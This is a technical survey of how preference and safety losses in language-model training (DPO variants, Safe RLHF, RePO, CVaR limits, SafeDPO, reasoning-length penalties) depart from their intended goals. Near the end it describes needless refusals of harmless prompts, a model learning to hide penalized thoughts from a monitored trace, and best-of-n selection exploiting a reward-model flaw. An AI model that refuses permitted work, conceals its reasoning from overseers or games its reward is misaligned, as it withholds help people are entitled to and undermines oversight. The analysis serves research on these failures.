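The bound is close to the true worst case. If labelers prefer one answer 60% of the time and the model predicts that they prefer it just under 50% of the time, the excess logistic loss is 0.0201, and the model's ranking agrees with labelers 40% of the time instead of 60%.

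### Preferences that no score can represent

This guarantee compares $f$ with functions that read both answers together and can return any number for each pair. Reward models and DPO instead give each answer its own score $s$ and subtract. Around any three answers, the differences cancel:

$$(s_A - s_B) + (s_B - s_C) + (s_C - s_A) = 0.$$

Human preferences need not have this property. Suppose labelers prefer A to B 60% of the time, B to C 90% of the time, and A to C 60% of the time. The odds are 1.5 for A over B and 9 for B over C. Under the Bradley-Terry model these multiply, so A should beat C with odds of 13.5, or 93% of the time. The log-odds of A over B, B over C, and C over A would sum to zero under the model, but here they sum to $0.41 + 2.20 - 0.41 = 2.20$. Wills and colleagues call this sum the curl. They measure the overall mismatch with the triangle-curl $I$, the average squared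 curl over random triples of answers, and prove that it is zero exactly when the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.

If the data contain equally many comparisons of each pair, the logistic loss is lowest when each answer's predicted number of wins matches its actual number. The win rates add up to 1.2 for A, 1.3 for B and 0.5 for C, so B gets the highest score, although most labelers prefer A to each of the others. The fitted scores are about 1.03 for A, 1.17 for B and 0 for C, which give A only a 46% chance of beating B. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, recall an earlier finding that a Bradley-Terry fit orders answers by Borda score, the share of its comparisons that an answer wins.

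Scores in the order A, B, C would agree with the majority on every pair, so minimizing the number of misranked pairs would avoid this mistake. The mistake is therefore relaxation error, although it also depends on giving each answer a single score, just as the failures of linear classifiers depended on both the loss and the model. If preferences are cyclic, however, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, each 60% of the time, no set of scores can agree with the majority on all three pairs, whatever the training loss.

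A larger model does not help in either case, because the limit comes from giving each answer a single number. For networks of ReLU units, Wills and colleagues show that the lowest achievable excess loss is at most $I/24$ plus a term that vanishes as the network grows. If all true and predicted probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, the excess loss is also at least $\delta^2 I/6$. With $I = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the best large network has an excess loss between about 0.002 and 0.04.

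A scoring model can rank every pair correctly and still have excess loss that training cannot remove. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 73% of the time, the curl is 1, but the logistic fit still puts the answers in the right order. Wills and colleagues leave to future work a practical way of estimating the triangle-curl from data, so their theorems don't show how much accuracy a scoring model loses on real preference data.

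Preferences can depart from Bradley-Terry even when each answer has a single reward. If labelers choose at random a fifth of the time and otherwise follow Bradley-Terry, answers with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 have a curl of about 0.14. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) treats this as a separate error, caused by assuming the wrong function from reward differences to choice probabilities. Its methods assume nothing about this function except that a larger difference never makes the better answer less likely to win. They also assume that the policy class contains the best policy, which is not true of the smaller models discussed below.

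### Near-identical answers

Wills and colleagues measure excess loss against the best of all functions. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, measure it against the best function in the hypothesis class, as H-consistency bounds do, and reach a much more negative result. Their theorem makes three assumptions about the class:

- It contains the function that scores every answer zero.
- For any pair of answers, some function in the class ranks them correctly.
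- For any $\epsilon > 0$, there are two different answers whose scores differ by less than $\epsilon$ under every function in the class.

They consider the last assumption natural for neural networks, which are continuous and so give similar scores to similar inputs. Under these assumptions, any H-consistency bound for the logistic loss, or for other continuous surrogates that never increase with the margin, must allow an error rate of 100% even when the excess surrogate loss is zero.

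The proof uses a dataset with only one pair of answers, whose scores differ by at most 0.01 under any function in the class. Labelers always prefer the second answer. The function that scores everything zero produces a tie, which Mohri and Zhong count as a choice of the first answer, so it is wrong every time. Its logistic loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693, while the best function in the class has a loss of at least $\log(1+e^{-0.01})$, or 0.688. As the answers become more alike, the difference between the two losses shrinks to zero, but the zero function's error rate stays at 100%.

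This is consistent with the bound of Wills and colleagues, which uses the excess loss over the best of all functions. That function could separate this pair perfectly and reach a loss of zero, so the excess is 0.693, which is too large for the bound to exclude any outcome.

The theorem concerns fits that come close to the lowest loss, and the function that minimizes the loss on this pair ranks it correctly, so the theorem does not show that DPO usually fails. It also assumes more than continuity. If some function ranks a pair correctly, multiplying all its scores by a large enough number separates the pair as widely as we like. A class that allows such rescaling can't satisfy the assumptions, so something has to limit the size of the scores, such as a bound on the weights.

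Mohri and Zhong also prove a positive result for models without such a limit. If the data contain a finite number of pairs with consistent labels, and the model can separate all of them and rescale its scores, minimizing DPO's loss ranks every pair correctly. Each misranked pair adds at least 0.69 to the total loss, so no misranked pairs remain once the total falls below that. The result covers only the pairs in the data. In practice, fine-tuning often trains only a small set of added weights, which can limit how far apart the scores move.

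Their repair asks for a margin. Instead of $\log(1+e^{-m})$, training minimizes $\log(1+e^{-(m-\gamma)})$, where $\gamma>0$ is the desired gap between the scores. A misranked pair then has a loss of at least $\log(1+e^{\gamma})$, so the error rate is at most

$$\frac{\text{average shifted loss}}{\log(1+e^{\gamma})}.$$

For example, an average shifted loss of 0.1 allows at most 2% errors when $\gamma = 5$. But the shift raises the loss for the same scores, and a model whose scores are limited may be unable to lower it. For the pair that no function can separate by more than 0.01, even the best shifted loss is 99.8% of the denominator, so the new guarantee still allows the wrong order on that pair. Mohri and Zhong's bound accounts for this problem in a separate term, the margin approximation gap, which is small only if the model can produce the required margins.

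Requiring a large margin between two answers that mean the same thing also makes little sense. Their method, structure-aware DPO (SA-DPO), makes the margin proportional to a measure of how much the answers differ in meaning. They compared it with DPO and with SimPO, an earlier method that uses a fixed margin and no reference policy. The table gives the share of test pairs that Llama-3-8B ranked correctly after training on the UltraFeedback dataset, averaged over five runs.

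| Method | Margin | Distinct answers | Similar answers | Most ambiguous 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | None | 76.6% | 71.6% | 59.0% |
| SimPO | Fixed | 78.0% | 72.2% | 65.0% |
| SA-DPO | Grows with distance | 79.0% | 73.4% | 70.0% |

On another dataset and model, SA-DPO had an accuracy of 79.8% for distinct answers, compared with 77.4% for DPO, and 74.6% for similar answers, compared with 72.7%. An automatic judge chose SA-DPO's answers over DPO's in 58.5% of comparisons. These gains are useful, but they aren't evidence of the collapse that the theorem allows, because DPO already ranked most pairs correctly.

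A test on 100 near-identical pairs is harder to interpret. DPO's loss stopped at 0.17, while SA-DPO's fell to 0.003. A loss of 0.17 corresponds to a score gap of about 1.7 in the right direction, so it does not indicate wrong rankings. SA-DPO also requires almost no margin on such pairs, which makes its loss function nearly identical to DPO's, so the change of loss function doesn't explain the difference in final values well.

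When the model's scores are limited, Mohri and Zhong also recommend losses that rise faster for negative margins, such as the cubic hinge loss $\max(0,1-m)^3$. Their theory gives such losses better guarantees for large requested margins. But a mislabeled pair with a margin of −20 has a cubic hinge loss of 9261, compared with a logistic loss of 20, so using these losses may increase the influence of labeling errors.

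### Uneven counts reverse the order

A policy with too few parameters can fail even if every preference follows the Bradley-Terry model and the data are unlimited. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, give an example with three answers. Their rewards are 1, 2 and 0, so we can call them the middle, best and worst answer. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and assigns them probabilities proportional to

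$$e^{\theta}, \quad e^{-\theta}, \quad 1.$$

Before training, $\theta = 0$, so all three answers are equally likely and the average reward is 1. A negative $\theta$ makes the best answer more likely and the middle one less likely. With $\beta = 1$, DPO's scores for the three answers are $\theta$, $-\theta$ and 0, apart from a constant that cancels. No value of $\theta$ matches the true rewards, so the $\theta$ that DPO fits is a compromise that depends on how many times each pair is compared.

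| Comparisons | Fitted $\theta$ | Middle answer | Best answer | Worst answer | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| Equal for all pairs | −0.43 | 21% | 48% | 31% | 1.17 |
| Middle against worst ten times as often | 0.40 | 47% | 21% | 32% | 0.90 |

When most comparisons are between the middle and the worst answer, DPO mainly learns to score the middle one higher. In this policy, that requires a positive $\theta$, which lowers the probability of the best answer, so training makes the policy worse. Two-stage RLHF would learn the rewards exactly from the same unlimited data, regardless of the comparison counts. With the same policy and $\beta = 1$, its second stage would reach an average reward of about 1.42.

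The logistic loss does not cause this reversal. A positive $\theta$ ranks only the middle-worst pair correctly, and a negative $\theta$ only the other two. Minimizing the number of misranked comparisons would choose a positive $\theta$ when the middle-worst pair appears more than 2.65 times as often as each of the others. Minimizing the logistic loss does so only above a ratio of 3.65. Between these ratios, minimizing the logistic loss gives a higher average reward than minimizing the exact count, so the relaxation error is negative.

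Giving the policy a separate parameter for each answer would solve the problem, since it could then match all three rewards. Real language models can't have one for every possible answer, so Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds adjustable offsets to the scores during training. A penalty confines the offsets to directions that, for small changes, do not affect which policy RLHF would choose. In the example, this means the middle and best answers must have the same offset. With $\theta = -0.5$, an offset of 1.5 for those two and none for the worst answer, the scores are exactly 1, 2 and 0. The fit therefore does not depend on the counts, and the average reward is about 1.20.

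AuxDPO adds two variables for each training pair. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark that covers many academic subjects. The model answered 25.4% of questions correctly before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When they trained on MMLU-Pro questions instead, the model answered 46.6% of held-out questions correctly after DPO and 52.0% after AuxDPO.

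### Pooling people who disagree

The examples so far have treated the labelers as a single source of preferences, but in practice the comparisons come from many people, who may want different things. Gölz and colleagues describe the usual fit as the reward function of a "mythical user" whose preferences best explain everyone's choices.

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example in which two groups of users choose between an answer and a neutral alternative of value 0. The answer is worth 1 to 70% of users and, say, −10 to the other 30%. Its average value is $0.7 - 3 = -2.3$, so users would be better off overall with the alternative. But the larger group chooses the answer 73% of the time and the smaller group almost never does, so the answer wins about 51% of comparisons and the logistic fit gives it a positive score. If the smaller group disliked the answer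 even more, the data would hardly change.

Counting misranked pairs gives the same result, because the answer does win most comparisons. To tell which kind of error is at work, we can ask whether exact counting or a larger scoring model would correct it:

| Example | Would counting errors exactly help? | Would a larger scoring model help? |
|---|---|---|
| A beats both others, but B has more wins | Yes | No |
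| Cyclic preferences | No | No |
| One-parameter policy, uneven counts | No | Yes |
| A strong minority objection | No | No |

When users' choices are pooled, the loss can also affect how much each user counts. Aouad and colleagues model scores as linear in a set of features, with separate feature weights for each user. When the differences between the answers' features are normally distributed, the logistic fit points in the direction of a weighted average of the users' preferences. Each user counts in proportion to the average variance of their choices, so people with the strongest preferences count less. An evenly split choice has a variance of 0.25, while one that goes the same way 95% of the time has a variance of about 0.05.

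Aouad and colleagues' sign estimator replaces the logistic loss with the 0-1 loss. If users' preferences are spread symmetrically around the average, the majority prefers the answer with the higher average value in any pair, so the scores with the fewest ranking errors put the answers in the right order. The logistic fit can still be biased under this symmetry. Aouad and colleagues note that replacing the 0-1 loss with a convex surrogate would essentially restore the original method. They instead use a sigmoid that becomes steeper during training, which makes the problem non-convex.

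In a test of the estimator, a language model imitated 200 survey respondents choosing between pairs of answers. The angle between the estimated and true average preferences fell from 63° to 41°, and the share of pairs in the wrong order fell from about 12% to 8%, even though symmetry did not hold exactly in these data. But where symmetry fails badly, as in the 70%/30% example, the sign estimator chooses the same harmful answer as the logistic fit. The guaranteed error bound also shrinks slowly, as the inverse cube root of the number of comparisons, so making it ten times smaller takes a thousand times as much data.

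Gölz and colleagues ask how much average value pooling can cost in the worst case. They suppose that each user values every answer between 0 and 1 and chooses according to a Bradley-Terry model, with these values multiplied by a number $b$ that sets how consistent the choices are. The distortion of a method is the highest average value that any policy could reach, divided by the value the method reaches. If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

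$$\frac b2\cdot\frac{1+e^{-b}}{1-e^{-b}}$$

when there are many answers. For $b = 5$, this is about 2.5, so even the best method may achieve only 40% of the possible value. The information is missing from the comparisons, and no loss can recover it.

RLHF and DPO can do much worse than this limit. Gölz and colleagues show that the two methods are equivalent in their setting, and that their distortion can grow exponentially with $b$ when training has to keep the policy close to the old one. In the example that proves this, labelers compare answers $a$ and $b'$ almost exclusively with a third answer, $c$, which the old policy almost never produces. Most users like $c$ best and slightly prefer $a$ to $b'$. A tiny minority strongly likes $b'$, so $b'$ beats $c$ slightly more often than $a$ does. The reward model therefore scores $b'$ above $a$. Training can't move much probability to $c$, so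 it moves probability to $b'$ instead, which has a far lower average value than $a$.

Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy whose answers would win, on average, at least half of their comparisons against those of any other permitted policy. It does not give each answer a single score. In the example where A beats both others but B has more wins, it would choose A. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion never exceeds the limit above, whichever pairs labelers compare and however close the policy must stay to the old one. For $b=5$, it still loses 60% of the possible value in the worst case, because it uses the same comparisons.

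Asking people for more than a choice between answers could supply some of the missing information. Viano and colleagues add ratings that estimate how much better the chosen answer is, and prove that accurate ratings let a model learn a good policy from far fewer examples than DPO needs. But their theory assumes one underlying reward, and averaging ratings from different people requires a common scale for comparing one person's strong objection with another's mild approval.

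## Safety penalties: average cost in place of a count of violations

An answer that most people prefer can still be harmful, so developers often train language models on a second measure too, a cost that is supposed to be high for harmful answers. Ideally no answer would be harmful. But no program can look up whether an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ does harm, so a cost model gives it a number $c(x,y)$, with positive numbers standing for harm. Training then limits or penalizes the average of some function $\phi$ of that number:

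$$P(\text{harmful}) \;\longrightarrow\; P(c > 0) \;\longrightarrow\; \mathbb{E}[\phi(c)].$$

The first arrow introduces proxy error, because the cost model scores some answers incorrectly. Relaxation error comes from the second arrow, where an average of $\phi(c)$ replaces the count of answers with positive cost.

### Limiting the average

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method that much later work builds on or criticizes. Labelers marked each answer as safe or unsafe and compared answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness comparisons train a reward model, and the harmlessness comparisons train the cost model, with an extra logistic loss that pushes the cost above zero for unsafe answers and below zero for safe ones.

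Dai and colleagues first write down a strict goal, which is to maximize the average reward while every answer the model can produce has $c(x,y) \le 0$. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for all possible answers, so they limit the average instead,

$$\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] + d \le 0,$$

and call the result a "surrogate objective". The constant $d$ sets how far below zero the average must be. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the limit.

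Suppose 90 of 100 answers have a cost of −1 and the other ten have a cost of 8. The average is $(-90+80)/100 = -0.1$, so the limit holds with $d = 0$ even though 10% of the answers are harmful. As in the linear relaxation of fairness constraints, the constraint uses a raw score in place of a yes-or-no decision. A larger $d$ would rule out this model, but no value of $d$ corresponds to a fixed share of harmful answers. If the 90 harmless answers had a cost of −10 each, the average would be −8.2 with the same ten harmful answers.

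The method can still greatly reduce harm. Dai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model in three rounds, adding new preference data each time and adversarial prompts from the second round on. The share of answers that people judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%.

### Charging only for positive cost

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem "safety compensation", because very safe answers offset harmful ones in the average. To isolate the effect, the researchers started from a model whose average cost already met the limit, although nearly half of its answers had a positive cost, meaning they were unsafe. Further training with the average limit did not make the model safer, but training that penalized only positive costs reduced the number of unsafe answers.

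Their method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces the average cost with

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(0,\, c(x,y))].$$

In the example this is 0.8 instead of −0.1, because negative costs no longer offset the ten harmful answers. An average of non-negative numbers is zero only if all of them are zero, so requiring an average of zero is the same as the strict goal. In practice training stops with the average above zero, and the size of each violation then matters again. An average of 0.8 could mean that 10% of answers have a cost of 8 or that 80% have a cost of 1.

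RePO splits the answers in each training batch by the sign of their cost. For answers with no positive cost, it only maximizes the reward. For the others, it weighs the reward against the cost, using a weight that grows with the average positive cost and never falls. The table compares the results with those of Safe RLHF. The change in reward is relative to the model before safety training.

| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Safe by the cost model | Safe by GPT-4 | Change in reward |
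|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

On Llama3.2-3B, the average cost under Safe RLHF was far below zero, yet almost a quarter of the answers had a positive cost. The same cost model was used in training and to score these answers, which could make both Safe RLHF and RePO look safer than they are. GPT-4 also rated RePO's answers as safer, but its evaluation used a partly different set of prompts, so its percentages aren't directly comparable with the cost model's.

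*Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) gives every training example its own limit and its own multiplier, which grows while that example violates the limit. For safety, the probability of refusal must be high enough on each harmful prompt and, to limit needless refusals, low enough on each harmless one.

Some of these limits may be impossible to meet, for instance because a label is wrong. Hounie and colleagues therefore let training relax the limit on an example by an amount $u$ and add a penalty proportional to the average of $u^2$. They compare this to the slack in a support vector machine. In tests on small language models, the method reduced the largest violations and mostly preserved performance. But squaring penalizes one large violation more than several small ones with the same total, so a badly mislabeled example can still have a lot of influence.

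### Limiting the worst answers

Another way to stop safe answers from offsetting harmful ones is to leave most of the safe ones out of the average. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of answers. It can be written as

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_\eta\Big\{\eta + \frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[\max(0,\,c-\eta)]\Big\},$$

where the best $\eta$ is the cost at which the worst fraction begins. Fixing $\eta$ at zero gives RePO's quantity divided by $\alpha$.

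| Quantity in the example | Value | Would a limit of zero hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | −0.1 | Yes |
| Average of $\max(0, c)$ | 0.8 | No |
| Average cost of the worst 20% | 3.5 | No |
| Average cost of the worst 10% | 8 | No |
| Share of answers with positive cost | 10% | No |

A CVaR limit that keeps the average cost of the worst 5% of answers at or below zero also limits the count of violations. If 5% or more of the answers had a positive cost, the worst 5% would all be positive and so would their average. The measured share of harmful answers must therefore stay below 5%. Within the worst 5%, however, four answers with a cost of −2 can still offset one with a cost of 8.

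Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the whole distribution of costs before and after training. Let $Q(q)$ be the cost that a fraction $q$ of the answers do not exceed. Their constraint is

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(0,\ Q_{\text{before}}(q) - Q_{\text{after}}(q)\big)\,dq \ge \kappa,$$

where the weights $w$ determine which parts of the distribution matter. CVaR weights look only at the highest costs. The constraint ignores any increases in cost, so a model could in principle meet it with equal weights by making its safest answers even safer while its worst ones got worse. Chittepu and colleagues report that such increases typically shrink towards zero near the end of training.

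On a 3-billion-parameter model, CVaR weights made 97% of answers safe according to the cost model, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 92% for equal weights. But the CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF, so the two rank in the opposite order by that measure. The CVaR version was also somewhat less helpful. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts, an automatic judge rated its answers less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 28.6% of cases and more harmful in 24.9%, a small difference given how much the results varied between training runs.

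The worst answers deserve more weight in a medical assistant than in a creative writing tool. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model that takes $\alpha$ as an input, so users can change it without retraining. The paper applies CVaR to the reward for each prompt instead of to a separate cost. The single model performed about as well as models each trained for one value of $\alpha$.

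### Needless refusals

A strict limit can also make a model refuse harmless requests, because refusing is usually the easiest way to be safe. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) returns to the strict goal and shows that the best policy gives every unsafe answer a probability of zero and otherwise follows the same formula as DPO.

SafeDPO trains towards this policy by editing the preference data. It swaps the two answers if labelers preferred an unsafe one to a safe one, and drops the pair if both are unsafe. It then minimizes DPO's logistic loss, with an optional extra margin between safe and unsafe answers. It needs only safe-or-unsafe labels, so the size of a cost doesn't affect training.

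Kim and colleagues tested SafeDPO on XSTest, which contains 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones, some of which only sound dangerous, such as a question about killing someone in a video game. All of SafeDPO's answers to the harmful prompts were harmless, compared with 84.5% of Safe RLHF's, but SafeDPO fully or partly refused 12.4% of the harmless prompts, compared with 3.2% for Safe RLHF. SafeDPO therefore gave 31 fewer harmful answers but made 23 more needless refusals.

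Kim and colleagues attribute the extra refusals to the strict constraint. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the constraint, because SafeDPO also differs from Safe RLHF in having no cost model and no reinforcement learning. On another set of prompts, human raters found almost no difference between the two methods, with safety scores of 0.943 and 0.932 and helpfulness scores of about 0.50 for both.

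### Why developers still use averages

The average has the practical advantage that every answer affects it. If 1% of answers are harmful, about half of all batches of 64 contain none, and in those batches a penalty on positive cost provides no training signal about safety. The average still rewards making borderline answers safer. CVaR with a small $\alpha$ has the same weakness as the penalty on positive cost, because it depends on only a few answers per batch.

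The usual theory of Lagrange multipliers also does not apply to the strict goal, because it requires some policy to have an average cost strictly below the limit. Here the limit is zero, and an average of non-negative costs cannot be negative. Peng and colleagues therefore treat their multiplier as a penalty weight that only grows, and cap it to keep training stable.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, defend the average explicitly, arguing that enforcing safety on each answer leads to "brittle max-violation optimization". Their penalty is a fixed weight times

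$$\max\big(0,\ \mathbb{E}[c] - d\big),$$

where $d$ is now the highest average they allow. They prove that a large enough weight keeps the average within any chosen distance of the limit, without an adjustable multiplier. But taking the positive part after averaging does not prevent compensation. In the example with ten harmful answers, the average is −0.1, so with $d=0$ the penalty is zero.

Their cost model reduces this problem because its scores lie between 0 and 1. If harmless answers score 0.05 and harmful ones 0.95, a model with 10% harmful answers has an average cost of 0.14, and no answer can score low enough to cancel a harmful one. A bounded cost therefore removes much of the relaxation error while keeping the average, as bounded surrogates do for fairness.

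These arguments show that strict limits are harder to train with, but RePO and SafeDPO both succeeded with them on models with several billion parameters. A reasonable compromise might be to train with average cost at first and switch to positive cost once violations are rare, though none of these experiments tests that.

### Penalties on the length of reasoning

Developers also use penalties to stop reasoning models from thinking for too long. These models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer, and every token of the trace costs computing time. The simplest penalty charges the same amount for each token. *Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) works out the consequence. If $\text{Acc}(L)$ is the accuracy with a trace of $L$ tokens, *Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) writes the reward as

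$$\text{Acc}(L) - \lambda L,$$

which is highest where one more token adds exactly $\lambda$ to the accuracy. Reasoning therefore stops while more of it would still help.

Suppose that accuracy on a problem is

$$\text{Acc}(L) = 0.8 - 0.3\,(1 - L/L^*)^2$$

up to a length of $L^*$, where it peaks at 80%. For a problem with $L^* = 2000$ and a charge of 0.1 per thousand tokens, the best length is 1333 tokens and the accuracy is 77%. For a harder problem with $L^* = 8000$, even the first token adds less than it costs. The best length is zero, and accuracy falls to 50%.

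With this curve, the problem has the same form as the lasso for a single coefficient. Like soft thresholding, the penalty shortens every trace and removes those whose benefit per token is too small. This parallel is an inference from the formulas, not an experimental finding, and real accuracy curves may look different.

A budget removes the penalty on short traces. If the same penalty applies only above 2000 tokens, the easier problem gets its full 2000 tokens and reaches 80% accuracy. The harder one also stops at 2000 tokens, with 63% accuracy, which is better than 50% but well below what the model could achieve. A budget therefore only partly resembles SCAD and MCP, which don't shrink large coefficients, because it still shortens long traces.

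Results from *StartLux-Decision* (2026), which trains models to reason before making decisions, fit this pattern. With a budget of 2048 tokens, the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter model rose by 2.5 points on problems where its earlier traces had been shorter than 512 tokens, but fell by 5.9 points where they had been 2048 to 4095 tokens long. A tighter budget of 512 tokens roughly halved the length of reasoning, but accuracy on the paper's DecisionPivot test was 52.9%, compared with 61.7% with no penalty.

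Removing the penalty made the traces 40% longer. About a third of them reached the 4096-token limit without finishing, compared with about a tenth under a budget of 3072 tokens.

Several designs try to fit the length penalty to the problem. *BudgetThinker* (2025) trains a model to aim for a stated number of tokens and penalizes exceeding it much more than falling short. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a penalty that is smaller per token on hard problems, where difficulty is estimated from the share of correct answers among several attempts. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes one that changes during training according to the model's accuracy. A poorly set penalty can hurt accuracy, which *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) reports collapses once answers become shorter than the model needs.

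*Not All Tokens Matter* instead proposes rewarding longer traces at first and penalizing length only once accuracy has stopped improving. The paper reports similar or higher accuracy with traces of similar or shorter length. But if the length penalty then stayed in place until training fully converged, the best length would again be the one where an extra token adds $\lambda$ to the accuracy. The schedule can help by letting the model learn to reason well first, but it doesn't remove the bias from the final objective.

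### When the measure is wrong

Most of these repairs change how training uses a measured quantity, not how that quantity is measured. A token count doesn't distinguish a useful step from a wasted one, whether the penalty starts at the first token or the two-thousandth. Similarly, a harmful answer with a negative cost satisfies an average limit, a CVaR limit and a strict limit, while a stricter limit more reliably suppresses a harmless answer that has a positive cost. Penalties on monitored reasoning have the same weakness, because a model can learn to leave the penalized thoughts out of its trace without changing what it does.

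Cost models make such mistakes. The one Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds classified 85.8% of test answers correctly. Pandit and colleagues found that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts more to alarming words than to meaning. In one of their examples, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock. A language model replies that this isn't realistic without a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith, and the cost model rates the reply unsafe.

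On XSTest, the same cost model was right only 7% of the time, compared with 89% for human judges. The 7% is surprisingly low, because a Safe RLHF cost model rated over 90% of the answers safe in one of Peng and colleagues' tests. Different prompts or a different cutoff may explain part of the gap.

Pandit and colleagues also blame how the cost model is trained. Six answers to a prompt give 15 comparisons but only six safety labels, so training the model to rank one harmless answer as more harmful than another can push its cost above zero. The ranking and label losses can conflict when rankings are noisy or scores are limited, but both can approach zero together if the rankings and labels agree and the scores can grow without limit.

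They trained their own cost model on 2500 answers that people had labeled safe or unsafe. People then compared answers from a model trained with this cost model and the fixed penalty to Safe RLHF's answers, and judged them less harmful in 677 of 1172 comparisons and more harmful in 455. Since the penalty still acts on an average, much of the gain probably came from the better cost model, which supports the view that proxy error is often the larger problem.

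Optimizing a proxy harder can make its error worse. In reward over-optimization, training keeps raising the measured reward after the true reward has begun to fall. Suppose a developer samples several answers and keeps the one with the highest measured reward. For 99% of answers, the measured reward equals the true reward and follows a standard normal distribution. A flaw in the reward model gives the other 1% a measured reward of 5, although their true reward is −5.

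| Answers sampled | Average measured reward of the one kept | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 8 | 1.70 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 4.09 | −2.25 |

This calculation involves no relaxation, because the developer picks the highest measured reward exactly. The chosen answer is usually good with eight samples, but with a hundred it usually exploits the flaw. The KL term in RLHF is partly a defense against this. Peng and colleagues also scale down the reward and cost terms in training to keep the model from learning to produce meaningless text that scores well.

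Automatic judges can hide the problem because they are also proxies. GPT-4 rated SafeDPO the most helpful of the methods Kim and colleagues compared, but human raters scored its helpfulness at 0.499, compared with 0.868 for the model before safety training. Kim and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 favors safe answers even when asked only about helpfulness, and they note that the human raters' criteria differed from the dataset's.

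Relaxation error can still be large enough to matter. In Peng and colleagues' test on Llama3.2-3B, penalizing only positive cost raised the share of safe answers by 15 percentage points according to the cost model and by 23 points according to GPT-4. But a better constraint can only remove violations that the cost model detects. Pandit and colleagues' improved cost model marked 898 of their model's answers as safe, but human experts found 56 of them harmful.
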